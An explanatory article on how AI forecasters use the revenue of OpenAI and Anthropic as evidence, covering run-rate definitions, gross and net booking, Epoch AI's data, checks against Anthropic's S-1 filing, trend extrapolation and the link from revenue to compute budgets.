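# AI company revenue as evidence in AI forecasting

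## What AI revenue figures measure and where they come from

AI forecasters use the revenue of AI companies as evidence of how useful AI has become and how fast it is likely to advance. They look mainly at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because both earn almost all their revenue by selling access to models they build themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. Much of this forecasting starts from figures that Epoch AI, a research institute, collects in a free public database.

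A customer who keeps paying for a model presumably finds it useful for something, whereas a high benchmark score shows only that the model can pass a test. Developers also use revenue to buy computing power, or "compute", which they need to train new models and to run existing ones for users. Revenue therefore gives some information about both demand today and the models of a year or two from now.

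Whether revenue is a leading indicator, meaning a measure that moves before the outcome being forecast, depends on the outcome. Revenue plausibly leads compute budgets, since a company with fast-growing sales can commit to larger data centres. It should also lead GDP statistics. Sales figures come out within weeks of a quarter's end, while a law firm that buys an AI system adds to national output only once the system helps it do more work, and statisticians then need time to count that work.

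Revenue probably lags capability. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, to the public in mid-2025. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the product reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Some of that growth came from better models, but a good part must have come from customers who needed months to try the tool and roll it out. A model that a company keeps for its own staff earns no revenue, however capable it is. Revenue growth can also understate growth in usage when prices fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

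### Annual, annualized and recurring revenue

Calendar-year revenue is what a company earned between 1 January and 31 December. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is revenue over a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue is scaled up the same way but includes only subscriptions and other repeating sources.

The three numbers nearly coincide when a company's sales are stable, but they can differ widely when it grows more than tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did around New Year 2026. Its calendar-year revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn*. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves roughly $2.1 billion for the fourth, which annualizes to about $8 billion. In February 2026 the company announced a run rate of $14 billion. A forecaster could defend using any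 of these as Anthropic's revenue at the turn of the year, though the largest is about three times the smallest.

Annual recurring revenue is a measure that comes from software companies that sell subscriptions, but much of an AI company's income comes from customers who pay for the volume of text their programs send to a model and get back from it. No contract obliges these customers to use as much next month, so on a strict reading their fees are not recurring, even if customers keep paying them in practice. Epoch AI treats the two measures as likely similar for most AI companies but warns that there may be discrepancies.

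Anthropic has published its own formula. In the second amendment to its share-offering documents, as Ehsan (2026) describes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, the company takes usage fees from the last 28 days and multiplies them by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees, last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

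In a hypothetical example with $5 billion of usage fees over 28 days and $1 billion of monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be (5 × 13) + (1 × 12) = $77 billion. Some commentators describe the method as 28 days times 13 and others as a month times 12, but the first formula applies only to usage fees and the second only to subscriptions. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, which matters when most customers are businesses that work less at weekends. An unnamed source had correctly described the same formula to Reuters Breakingviews in May, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied into his notes.

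The multiplier magnifies any unusual rise or fall in revenue during the window. Another of Willison's notes (Willison, 2026) relays an Axios item in which a consultant described a client that had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on Claude licences. The story is anonymous and third-hand. If it is true and Anthropic billed the full amount, the oversight added $6.5 billion to the run rate, which was then about $47 billion in total. Anthropic cautions, in Ehsan's account, that holidays can move the figure and that it can include fees from customers later found in breach of the company's usage policies. The company also describes the run rate as neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), adds that the figure rests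 on internal data that no outside party has verified.

### Gross and net booking

AI companies sell partly through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer the models to their own customers and keep a share of the price. Suppose a customer buys $100 of model use this way and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure). The AI company reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it uses gross booking, or $80 of revenue if it uses net booking. It has $80 left either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross booking.

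Anthropic books sales through cloud partners gross. It counts the full sale as revenue and lists the partner's share under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026), also found gross booking of cloud-marketplace sales in the company's filing. OpenAI counts only its own share in some partner channels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The two companies' revenue totals are therefore not directly comparable.

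Net booking would lower a company's reported revenue by the fraction of its sales that goes through resellers, multiplied by the fraction of the price that resellers keep. If 40% of Anthropic's sales went through clouds that kept 20%, its total would fall by 8%. To bring its $17 billion quarter down to OpenAI's $10 billion, resellers would have to keep about 41% of Anthropic's total sales, including its direct sales. That seems very unlikely, so Anthropic probably had more revenue than OpenAI that quarter whichever method is used for Anthropic, though the size of its lead is much less certain.

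The choice between gross and net reporting affects growth rates less than revenue levels. If the resellers' share of sales and their commission stay constant, gross and net revenue grow at the same rate. The growth rates differ when the mix of sales channels changes, and OpenAI's mix may soon change. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that the company's contract with Microsoft had held it back from selling through other clouds and that she expected such sales to be a strong driver in 2027, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. If OpenAI books the new sales net, each customer who switches from buying directly to buying through a cloud will lower its reported revenue, even though the customer spends the same amount.

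Gross revenue is closer to what customers are willing to pay for AI, while net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend on its next data centre, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's question.

### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI first estimated AI company revenue in 2025. The estimate covered 2023 and 2024, when the companies published very little, and Epoch assumed that each report could be off by 30% in either direction. In September 2025 Epoch launched a standing database of AI companies, which also covers funding, staff, usage and spending on compute.

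AI revenue figures come from three sources. Journalists obtain material that companies have shown to investors, or talk to people who have seen it. Executives give figures in interviews. Companies also publish figures in announcements, often when they raise money. For example, in its post about its Series G funding round, which Willison quotes, Anthropic gave its run rate as $14 billion and its growth as more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Epoch AI uses only public reports of these kinds, not proprietary databases, so that anyone can trace a number to its source.

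*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) lists the fields in each revenue record: the company, the date the figure applies to, the date it was reported, the revenue as an annual amount, the type of figure (annualized, recurring, yearly, quarterly, or revenue from a single product), links to up to three sources, and notes with relevant quotations. A label separates company disclosures from media reports, which are facts that only the press has published, usually from an insider or a leaked document. Another label grades confidence as "confident", "likely" or "uncertain". The sample record in the documentation is OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million, which The Information, a technology news site, published in August 2023. Epoch AI grades this figure "likely".

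Anyone fitting a curve to the database has two reasons to be careful. The evidence was thin at the start, with 26 of the 30 revenue records in September 2025 resting on a single report each. The field for annual revenue level can also hold either a run rate or a full year's revenue. In the OpenAI example, the year's total is dated 31 December 2022. A fast-growing company's full-year total reflects conditions around the middle of the year or somewhat later, so plotting it at the end of December next to true run rates makes the company look much smaller than it was. With Anthropic's 2025 figures, the error would be close to a factor of two. Users can avoid this error by using the type field to separate the two kinds of number.

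Epoch AI's revenue data have large omissions. Epoch has prioritized what it calls "pure-play" companies, those with no other major business. Google sells its Gemini models to consumers and businesses, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants, but the series includes neither company's AI sales. Alibaba was missing for lack of data. The database also at first left out companies that build products on other firms' models, such as Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. Leaving them out avoids counting some revenue twice, because part of what Anysphere's customers pay goes to the model developers. Still, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only a lower bound on what the world spends on AI models, and it could mislead about the trend if many customers moved to or from Google.

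### Press reports against Anthropic's filing

Until late 2026, outsiders had few ways to check any of this. Epoch AI warned users that companies sometimes make false claims, that journalism is an imperfect check on them, and that accounting practices may differ between companies. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company offers shares to the public. The filing listed revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

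That first version gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, from which Cape Fear Advisors calculated a figure of about $16.9 billion. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided the dollar amount. Revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, compared with $11.555 billion in the previous three months and $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

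The leaked figures closely matched the filed ones. In August Anthropic told investors that second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and the filed figure is $11.555 billion. On 14 October it told investors at an event in San Francisco that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is within 1% of the filed figure. The Financial Times reported the third-quarter figure first. Reuters then cited two people who had attended the event, and Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter. Because all three outlets were reporting on the same event, their agreement shows that the journalists heard the figure correctly, but it is very weak evidence that Anthropic had calculated it correctly.

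Run rates allow a harder test, because Anthropic and its investors had been quoting them for months before anyone could compare them with accounts. If they were accurate, each quarter's filed revenue multiplied by four should be close to the run rates from around the same time. Futurum Group lists the run rates from the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (International Business Times, 18 August 2026) gives $65 billion, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for 30 September, a figure that does not appear in the filing.

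| Quarter | Filed revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rates from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $5.5bn | $5bn (July; Epoch AI's record) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | $14bn (February), $19bn (March) (Futurum Group) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | $30bn (April), over $47bn (Series H funding round) (Futurum Group) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | $65bn (August; International Business Times), $71bn (30 September; Ehsan) |

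The table's first-quarter figure is first-half revenue minus second-quarter revenue. The figures are consistent with one another. In the last two rows, annualized quarterly revenue falls between an earlier run rate and a later one, as it should when revenue is rising. Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for July 2025 is about 10% below annualized revenue for that quarter, as expected for the quarter's first month. The assumed error of 30% therefore looks larger than necessary, at least for Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

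This test is limited because the quarterly accounts for 2026 are unaudited and the filing doesn't cover 2023 or most of 2024, the years of Epoch AI's first estimate, when revenue was small and reports were few. For Anthropic in the period the filing covers, though, false reporting seems to be a minor problem compared with the differences between measures. Mistaking a calendar-year total for a run rate causes a much larger error than trusting a leaked figure.

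In the second amendment, which the Securities and Exchange Commission accepted on 10 November, Anthropic gave its first official run rate in these documents, about $81 billion on 31 October. This is about 19% above annualized third-quarter revenue, and Ehsan attributes the gap to the different periods the two figures cover. If revenue had grown at a constant monthly rate from the second quarter through the third, September would have brought in about 38% of the third quarter's total, and the run rate at the end of September would have been about $77 billion. Ehsan's $71 billion is lower, which suggests that growth slowed within the quarter and picked up again in October, though the estimate may also be a little off.

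OpenAI's revenue figures can't be tested in a comparable way, because the company has put off any public listing until 2027 and outsiders have no prospectus to read, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its third-quarter figure of $10 billion was first leaked to The Information, which attributed it in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* to a person familiar with what the company had told investors. Friar later gave the same figure publicly, along with an annualized figure of about $50 billion. In Epoch AI's terms, her statement changed the $10 billion figure from a media report to a company disclosure, though the number stayed the same.

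Her statements can at least be checked against one another. According to 杨, she said that business sales had doubled since the second quarter, consumer sales had risen 20%, and each now made up half of revenue. Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, so second-quarter sales would have been $2.5 billion to businesses and about $4.2 billion to consumers. The sum, about $6.7 billion, matches the second-quarter total that 凤凰网 gives.

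OpenAI's $50 billion run rate is harder to explain. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion, and constant growth from the second quarter would put the run rate at the end of September near $45 billion. If the $50 billion annualizes one month's revenue, OpenAI would have needed about $4.2 billion in September alone, or 42% of the quarter's revenue. That could well have happened, since The Straits Times describes the company as regaining momentum with new models. But OpenAI may also be annualizing a period shorter than a month that gives a higher figure. Because it hasn't published a formula as Anthropic has, nobody outside the company can tell which.

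## Fitting a growth trend and projecting it forward

Once forecasters have a series of comparable run rates, they usually fit an exponential trend, which assumes that revenue multiplies by the same factor every year. If R₀ is revenue at the start and g is the yearly growth factor, revenue after t years is

R(t) = R₀ × g^t

Taking logarithms gives log R(t) = log R₀ + t × log g, the equation of a straight line. The forecaster plots the logarithm of each revenue figure against its date, finds the line that passes closest to the points, and calculates the growth factor from the slope. On this scale, a 10% error counts equally for a $1 billion figure and a $50 billion one. Without the logarithm, the latest and largest figures would dominate the fit.

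A harder question is whether one line is enough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI compared a model with a single growth rate to one whose rate changes once, at a break date. The second model can bend, so it always fits at least as well, and a closer fit alone is no reason to prefer it. Epoch therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each quantity it has to estimate. For a fit of this kind the usual form is

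BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of estimated quantities, and the lower score wins. With 12 data points, for example, adding a second growth rate and a break date would cost 2 × ln 12, or about 5. The bent line would have to cut the average squared error by about a third to make up for that.

For OpenAI, a trend line with a break in it did better than a straight one. Revenue grew 13.8× a year before the break, at the end of 2023, and 3.2× a year from then until August 2025 (90% interval 3.0× to 3.4×). OpenAI's run rate that August was $13 billion. Four or five more months at 3.2× a year give $19 billion to $21 billion by the end of December, and Epoch wrote that the company was on track to exceed $20 billion. The actual figure was about $21 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a combined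 $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, from which I subtracted Anthropic's $9 billion.

This was an easy test, though, because over five months any growth rate between 2.5× and 4× a year would have given a projection between $19 billion and $23 billion.

### When would Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

Epoch AI made a riskier forecast in February 2026. It fitted separate trend lines to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates, starting when each company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4× a year (90% interval 3.3× to 3.6×) and Anthropic's 10× (8× to 12×). The projected lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the crossing date of February 2026 to April 2027.

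Both lines fitted the past extremely well, but the interval reflects only the scatter of the points around them. It doesn't include the chance that growth itself would change, as Epoch AI acknowledged. In a shorter version of its analysis, Epoch called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

Epoch also fitted Anthropic's revenue with a line that bends once, in July 2025, after which growth slows to 7× a year. This fit was favoured 7 to 1 over a straight line under the BIC, and it moved the projected crossing to December 2026.

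The starting point matters about as much as the growth rate. If OpenAI starts at R_O and Anthropic at R_A, with growth factors g_O and g_A, the time until they meet is

t = ln(R_O / R_A) ÷ ln(g_A / g_O)

With the run rates reported at the beginning of 2026, $21 billion and $9 billion, and Epoch's growth rates of 3.4× and 10× a year, t is 0.79 years. The companies' run rates then meet in October at about $55 billion, two months later than in Epoch's forecast. The dates differ because a fitted line needn't pass through the latest data point. Epoch's crossing point implies that its line for Anthropic stood at $10 billion to $11 billion at the start of the year, above the reported $9 billion.

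| Method | Crossing | Run rate at crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, one rate each | August 2026 | $43bn |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic slowing to 7× | December 2026 | not given |
| Epoch AI's one-rate growth, from reported figures at the start of 2026 | October 2026 | $55bn |
| The companies' own plans (2.2× and 4×), from the same figures | about June 2027 | $64bn |
| Reported run rates | April or May 2026 | about $30bn |

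Anthropic overtook OpenAI sooner than any of these projections implied. OpenAI was above $25 billion in late February, according to Forbes figures in MarketScale's *AI startups collectively raised $305.6 billion*. Anthropic announced on 6 April that it had passed $30 billion, as Willison noted. Growing at 3.4× a year, OpenAI would have reached $28 billion or $29 billion by then, so the reported figures probably crossed around that week, and by May at the latest.

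Anthropic books revenue gross, which makes its revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's in this comparison. Investors later tried to restate OpenAI's September run rate by Anthropic's method and arrived at about $70 billion instead of $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If the same 40% upward adjustment applied in the spring, OpenAI was still ahead in early April, at about $40 billion, but Anthropic had passed OpenAI by the time it announced $47 billion in May. The adjustment is rough, and it would have brought the companies almost level again by the end of September.

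The actual date fell inside Epoch's 90% interval, near the early end. The bent line had the better BIC score but predicted less accurately than the straight one. It correctly reflected a slowdown in late 2025, but Anthropic's growth then sped up. Anthropic's revenue started the year at $9 billion. Growth of 7× a year would have raised it to about $46 billion by the end of October, and growth of 10× a year to $61 billion. It actually reached $81 billion. OpenAI's revenue stayed close to its trend line, which projected $53 billion for the end of September. The company reported almost $50 billion.

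### The 2026 acceleration and slowdown

Anthropic's growth in 2026 can look explosive or fairly ordinary for an AI company, depending on the months chosen. Annualized growth over a window is the ratio of the last figure to the first, raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. The July figure below comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the September figure is Ehsan's estimate.

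| Window in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Annualized growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January to end of July | $9bn to $65bn | 30× |
| End of July to end of September | $65bn to $71bn | 1.7× |
| October | $71bn to $81bn | 4.9× |
| End of July to end of October | $65bn to $81bn | 2.4× |
| Start of January to end of October | $9bn to $81bn | 14× |

Annualizing growth from a short window magnifies errors in the revenue figures. If one of the two figures is off by 5%, growth annualized from a single month is off by a factor of 1.05^12, or about 1.8, while growth measured over a full year is off by 5%. October's 4.9× is therefore very weak evidence of the growth trend. If the run rate instead rose steadily from the end of July to the end of October, it was about $75 billion at the end of September, and October's growth annualizes to only 2.4×.

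Even so, the slowdown since July is probably real. It shows up over three months, and no plausible error in the endpoints would bring 2.4× close to 30×. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. That still annualizes to 4.6×, well above 2.4×, partly because a quarterly total reflects all three months, and the third quarter's total benefited from the surge in May, June and July. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since third-quarter growth would have been only about 52% without the roughly $600 million they cost Anthropic.

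Changes of definition distort growth estimates even more over short windows, as OpenAI's figures showed that autumn. Reports put its run rate above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, which implies annualized growth of 88×. With the correct September figure of about $50 billion, growth falls to 6×. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that even these two figures aren't comparable, because the August one included income that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. Dina also relays a statement by Friar, the finance chief, that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. That annualizes to about 8×, which is the better estimate because it presumably uses one definition throughout. It suggests that OpenAI's growth was speeding up while Anthropic's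 was slowing down.

### Combining the two companies

Some of Anthropic's growth came from customers switching from OpenAI, for example when a business moves its programmers from one company's coding tool to the other's. This raises Anthropic's revenue without raising overall demand for AI. To remove this effect, You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together. The total went from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026, and $105 billion by August. You and Bye give the yearly growth rates as 3.1×, 4.7× and 7.5×.

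The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic could still mislead if both were taking customers from smaller rivals. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that The Information's database of 34 AI startups showed nearly $80 billion of annualized revenue in June, up 112% in six months. OpenAI and Anthropic had 89% of it, up 4.5 percentage points over the same period. At that rate, the whole group was growing about 4.5× a year and the two leaders about 5×, so customers taken from other startups contributed little to the leaders' growth. The database, like Epoch AI's series, leaves out Google and Microsoft.

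The booking problem also affects the companies' combined revenue. When a customer who buys through a cloud switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, combined revenue can rise even though the customer pays the same amount. Anthropic's share of the total rose from 30% to about 60% in 2026, so the difference in booking must have inflated combined growth a little.

Combined revenue growth also slowed during the year. The total was around $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, so it nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. They warn against taking these calculations literally because the dates of the reports are uncertain. The total was about $121 billion by the end of September, which suggests a growth rate of only 2–3× a year after early August. Over the first nine months, the rate was 6.4× a year, still faster than in 2025.

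You and Bye consider whether 2026 was a one-off. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took OpenAI from a niche business to $1 billion of annualized revenue in 2023, and its growth then fell to about 3×. Coding agents may have passed a similar threshold with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the second burst of growth would fade in the same way. On this view, the long exponential is a stack of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of revenue describes the stack well as long as new curves keep arriving at about the same pace, but the fit doesn't show whether another curve is coming.

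### Precedents and company plans

OpenAI's reported plan to grow its revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029 would be faster than any precedent Epoch AI found in October 2025. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Epoch found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, growing 39% a year on average. To reach $100 billion in 2028, OpenAI would have to almost double its revenue every year for three years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that it could get there in 2027, according to Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*.

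A forecaster who had treated the historical record as a ceiling would have badly underestimated growth. Growth of 39% would have brought the two companies' combined run rate to $42 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed that in the first quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) found no company, in any industry or era, that had grown as quickly at Anthropic's size without acquisitions.

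I would be wrong, however, to drop base rates altogether on this evidence.

Forecasters fit trends to OpenAI and Anthropic because these are the companies that kept growing. According to You and Bye, every other dedicated model developer had revenue below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Extrapolating early growth at those companies would probably have produced less accurate forecasts. Precedents also matter more over longer periods. A trend can easily continue for another quarter, but at 3× a year the two companies' combined run rate would pass $1 trillion within two years.

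OpenAI and Anthropic planned for slower growth than the trend lines implied. Epoch AI cites reporting that, for 2026, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2× and Anthropic projected 4× or less. Applied to run rates, those multiples give $46 billion for OpenAI and at most $36 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year. Anthropic passed its figure by May and OpenAI by September. If Anthropic's plan referred to calendar-year revenue instead, the company still beat it, because the $33.2 billion that EconoTimes gives for the first nine months is already seven times the total for 2025.

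Anthropic's plans for 2025 had also been too low. According to The Information, its base case was $2 billion of revenue and its optimistic case was $4 billion. Its actual revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. Two years are a short record, but they suggest that Anthropic's plans are closer to a floor than a central estimate.

OpenAI has since raised its forecast. According to Dina, Bloomberg reported in October that the company expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of 2026, close to the $71 billion that Epoch's 3.4× trend gives when started from $21 billion. Reaching that level would take growth of 40% in the last quarter, after 70% in the third. Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, as Ehsan reports. Companies have legal reasons to put such warnings in a prospectus, so the slower figures since July are better evidence of a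 slowdown than the warning.

### How well forecasters have done

People who follow AI closely have underestimated AI companies' revenue too. The forecasting organisation Sage surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, as described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. One question asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's aggregate forecast is the median of the respondents' own median forecasts. That aggregate was $16 billion, while the actual revenue was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

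The respondents were also overconfident. Of the 111 who gave a valid 80% interval for revenue, only 57.7% captured the right answer, the lowest share Epoch reports for any question. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and the group's median forecasts for most technical benchmarks were close, so they were hardly sceptical about AI.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey overall, predicted about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra first suspected having misread the question as being about total revenue in 2025, which did turn out close to $17 billion. But Cotra had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was a run rate, by a growth factor, so the misreading wouldn't have changed the forecast.

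The starting figure was a bigger problem. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion (Cotra recalls about $4.5 billion), using an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Revenue grew 4.8× in 2025 from that higher base, compared with nearly 7× from the survey's figure.

Cotra's forecast implied growth of about 3.8×, which would have given $24 billion from the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion. On a log scale, the outdated baseline therefore accounts for more than half of her error. The survey's aggregate implied growth of 3.4×, which would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly half of its error. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth expectations, because many of the respondents who explained their reasoning had extrapolated growth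 of 2× to 3× a year, and even 3× from the corrected baseline gives only $19 billion. The outdated baseline and the low growth expectations both made the forecasts too low.

Nine forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did slightly better in February 2025. Their median forecast on the same question was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of their distribution ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues*, 2025).

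For December 2026, Cotra's median for the same three companies is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Cotra describes the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would give about $150 billion. The latest figures, $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and almost $50 billion for OpenAI a month earlier, already total about $130 billion without xAI. If OpenAI reaches its $70 billion and Anthropic keeps growing at 2.4× a year, the two will end 2026 at about $164 billion. That would be 50% above Cotra's median but well within the 20th to 80th percentile range, and a smaller miss than the year before.

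## From revenue to computing budgets

AI forecasters care about revenue growth partly because revenue pays for compute. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue and the investment it attracts buy more compute, and the compute produces better AI. If each of these effects had a fixed size, a forecaster could turn a revenue trend directly into a forecast of AI progress.

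The link from revenue to compute varies a great deal between companies and over time. A company's computing budget follows an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

C = s × R + F

Here C is a company's spending on compute, R is its revenue, s is the share of revenue it spends on compute, and F is the money from shareholders or lenders that it spends on compute. Outsiders can't observe s and F exactly, because money from customers and investors ends up in the same bank account. But F must be positive whenever C is greater than R.

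OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than its revenue of $13 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and spent nearly $10 billion on compute. A forecaster who ranked the two companies' computing budgets by their revenue would probably have put them in the wrong order.

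The difference partly reflects how much risk each company chose to take, since companies have to order compute long before they know how much their customers will buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly on future demand. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim argued that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic's compute purchases in the third quarter of 2026 support Kim's argument. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments that quarter, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

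### From a budget to a training run

Only part of a computing budget goes into training new models. Companies also pay for inference, which means running finished models for customers, and for experiments that never become a product. Spending on final training runs, T, is therefore

T = f × d × C

where d is the share of compute spending that goes to research and development, and f is the share of research spending that goes into the final runs behind released models. Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and share-offering documents for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

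| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,500m | $4,100m | $2,700m | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53m | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27m | $183m | $9m | 95% |

Anthropic spent 0.9 times its revenue on research compute, MiniMax 2.7 times and Z.ai 6.8 times. Revenue would have been almost useless for predicting research spending at the two smaller companies, because investors paid for most of that spending.

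OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025 and used a higher share for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. That finding is two years old, and no comparable estimate exists for 2026. If the same pattern held in 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $16 billion compute budget on research, including less than $4 billion on final training runs for all the models it trained that year. Treating the whole budget as the cost of the next model would then overstate that cost more than fourfold.

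Fast revenue growth can reduce the compute available for research in the short run, because new customers need chips immediately and new data centres take time to build. The fall in the share of OpenAI's compute used for research between 2024 and 2025 is consistent with this explanation, although the company's total compute grew so quickly that the amount used for research still rose.

### Anthropic's compute spending in 2026

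Anthropic's filing gives much more detail on how revenue relates to compute. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.86 billion in the third quarter and $18.81 billion over the first nine months, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, and the reported year-over-year growth of 382% implies about $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

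| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.0bn | $0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $1.72 |

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold while its compute spending grew less than fivefold. A forecaster who assumed in 2025 that the two would grow together would have predicted about $25 billion of compute spending for that quarter, two and a half times the actual figure. Revenue grew faster because, at the start of that period, compute cost more than Anthropic's entire revenue.

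The third quarter's spending comes to about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth rate at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. These rates are for spending in dollars, and computing power can grow faster or more slowly. Chips normally give more computing power per dollar each year, but rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight.

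Short-term contracts also affected what Anthropic got for its money. If it bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, a premium of about 50% over long-term prices on the $5.0 billion would explain the whole fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic hasn't published the premium. InterCapital describes a contract with SpaceX that may count as short-term, for $1.25 billion a month with a 90-day exit clause.

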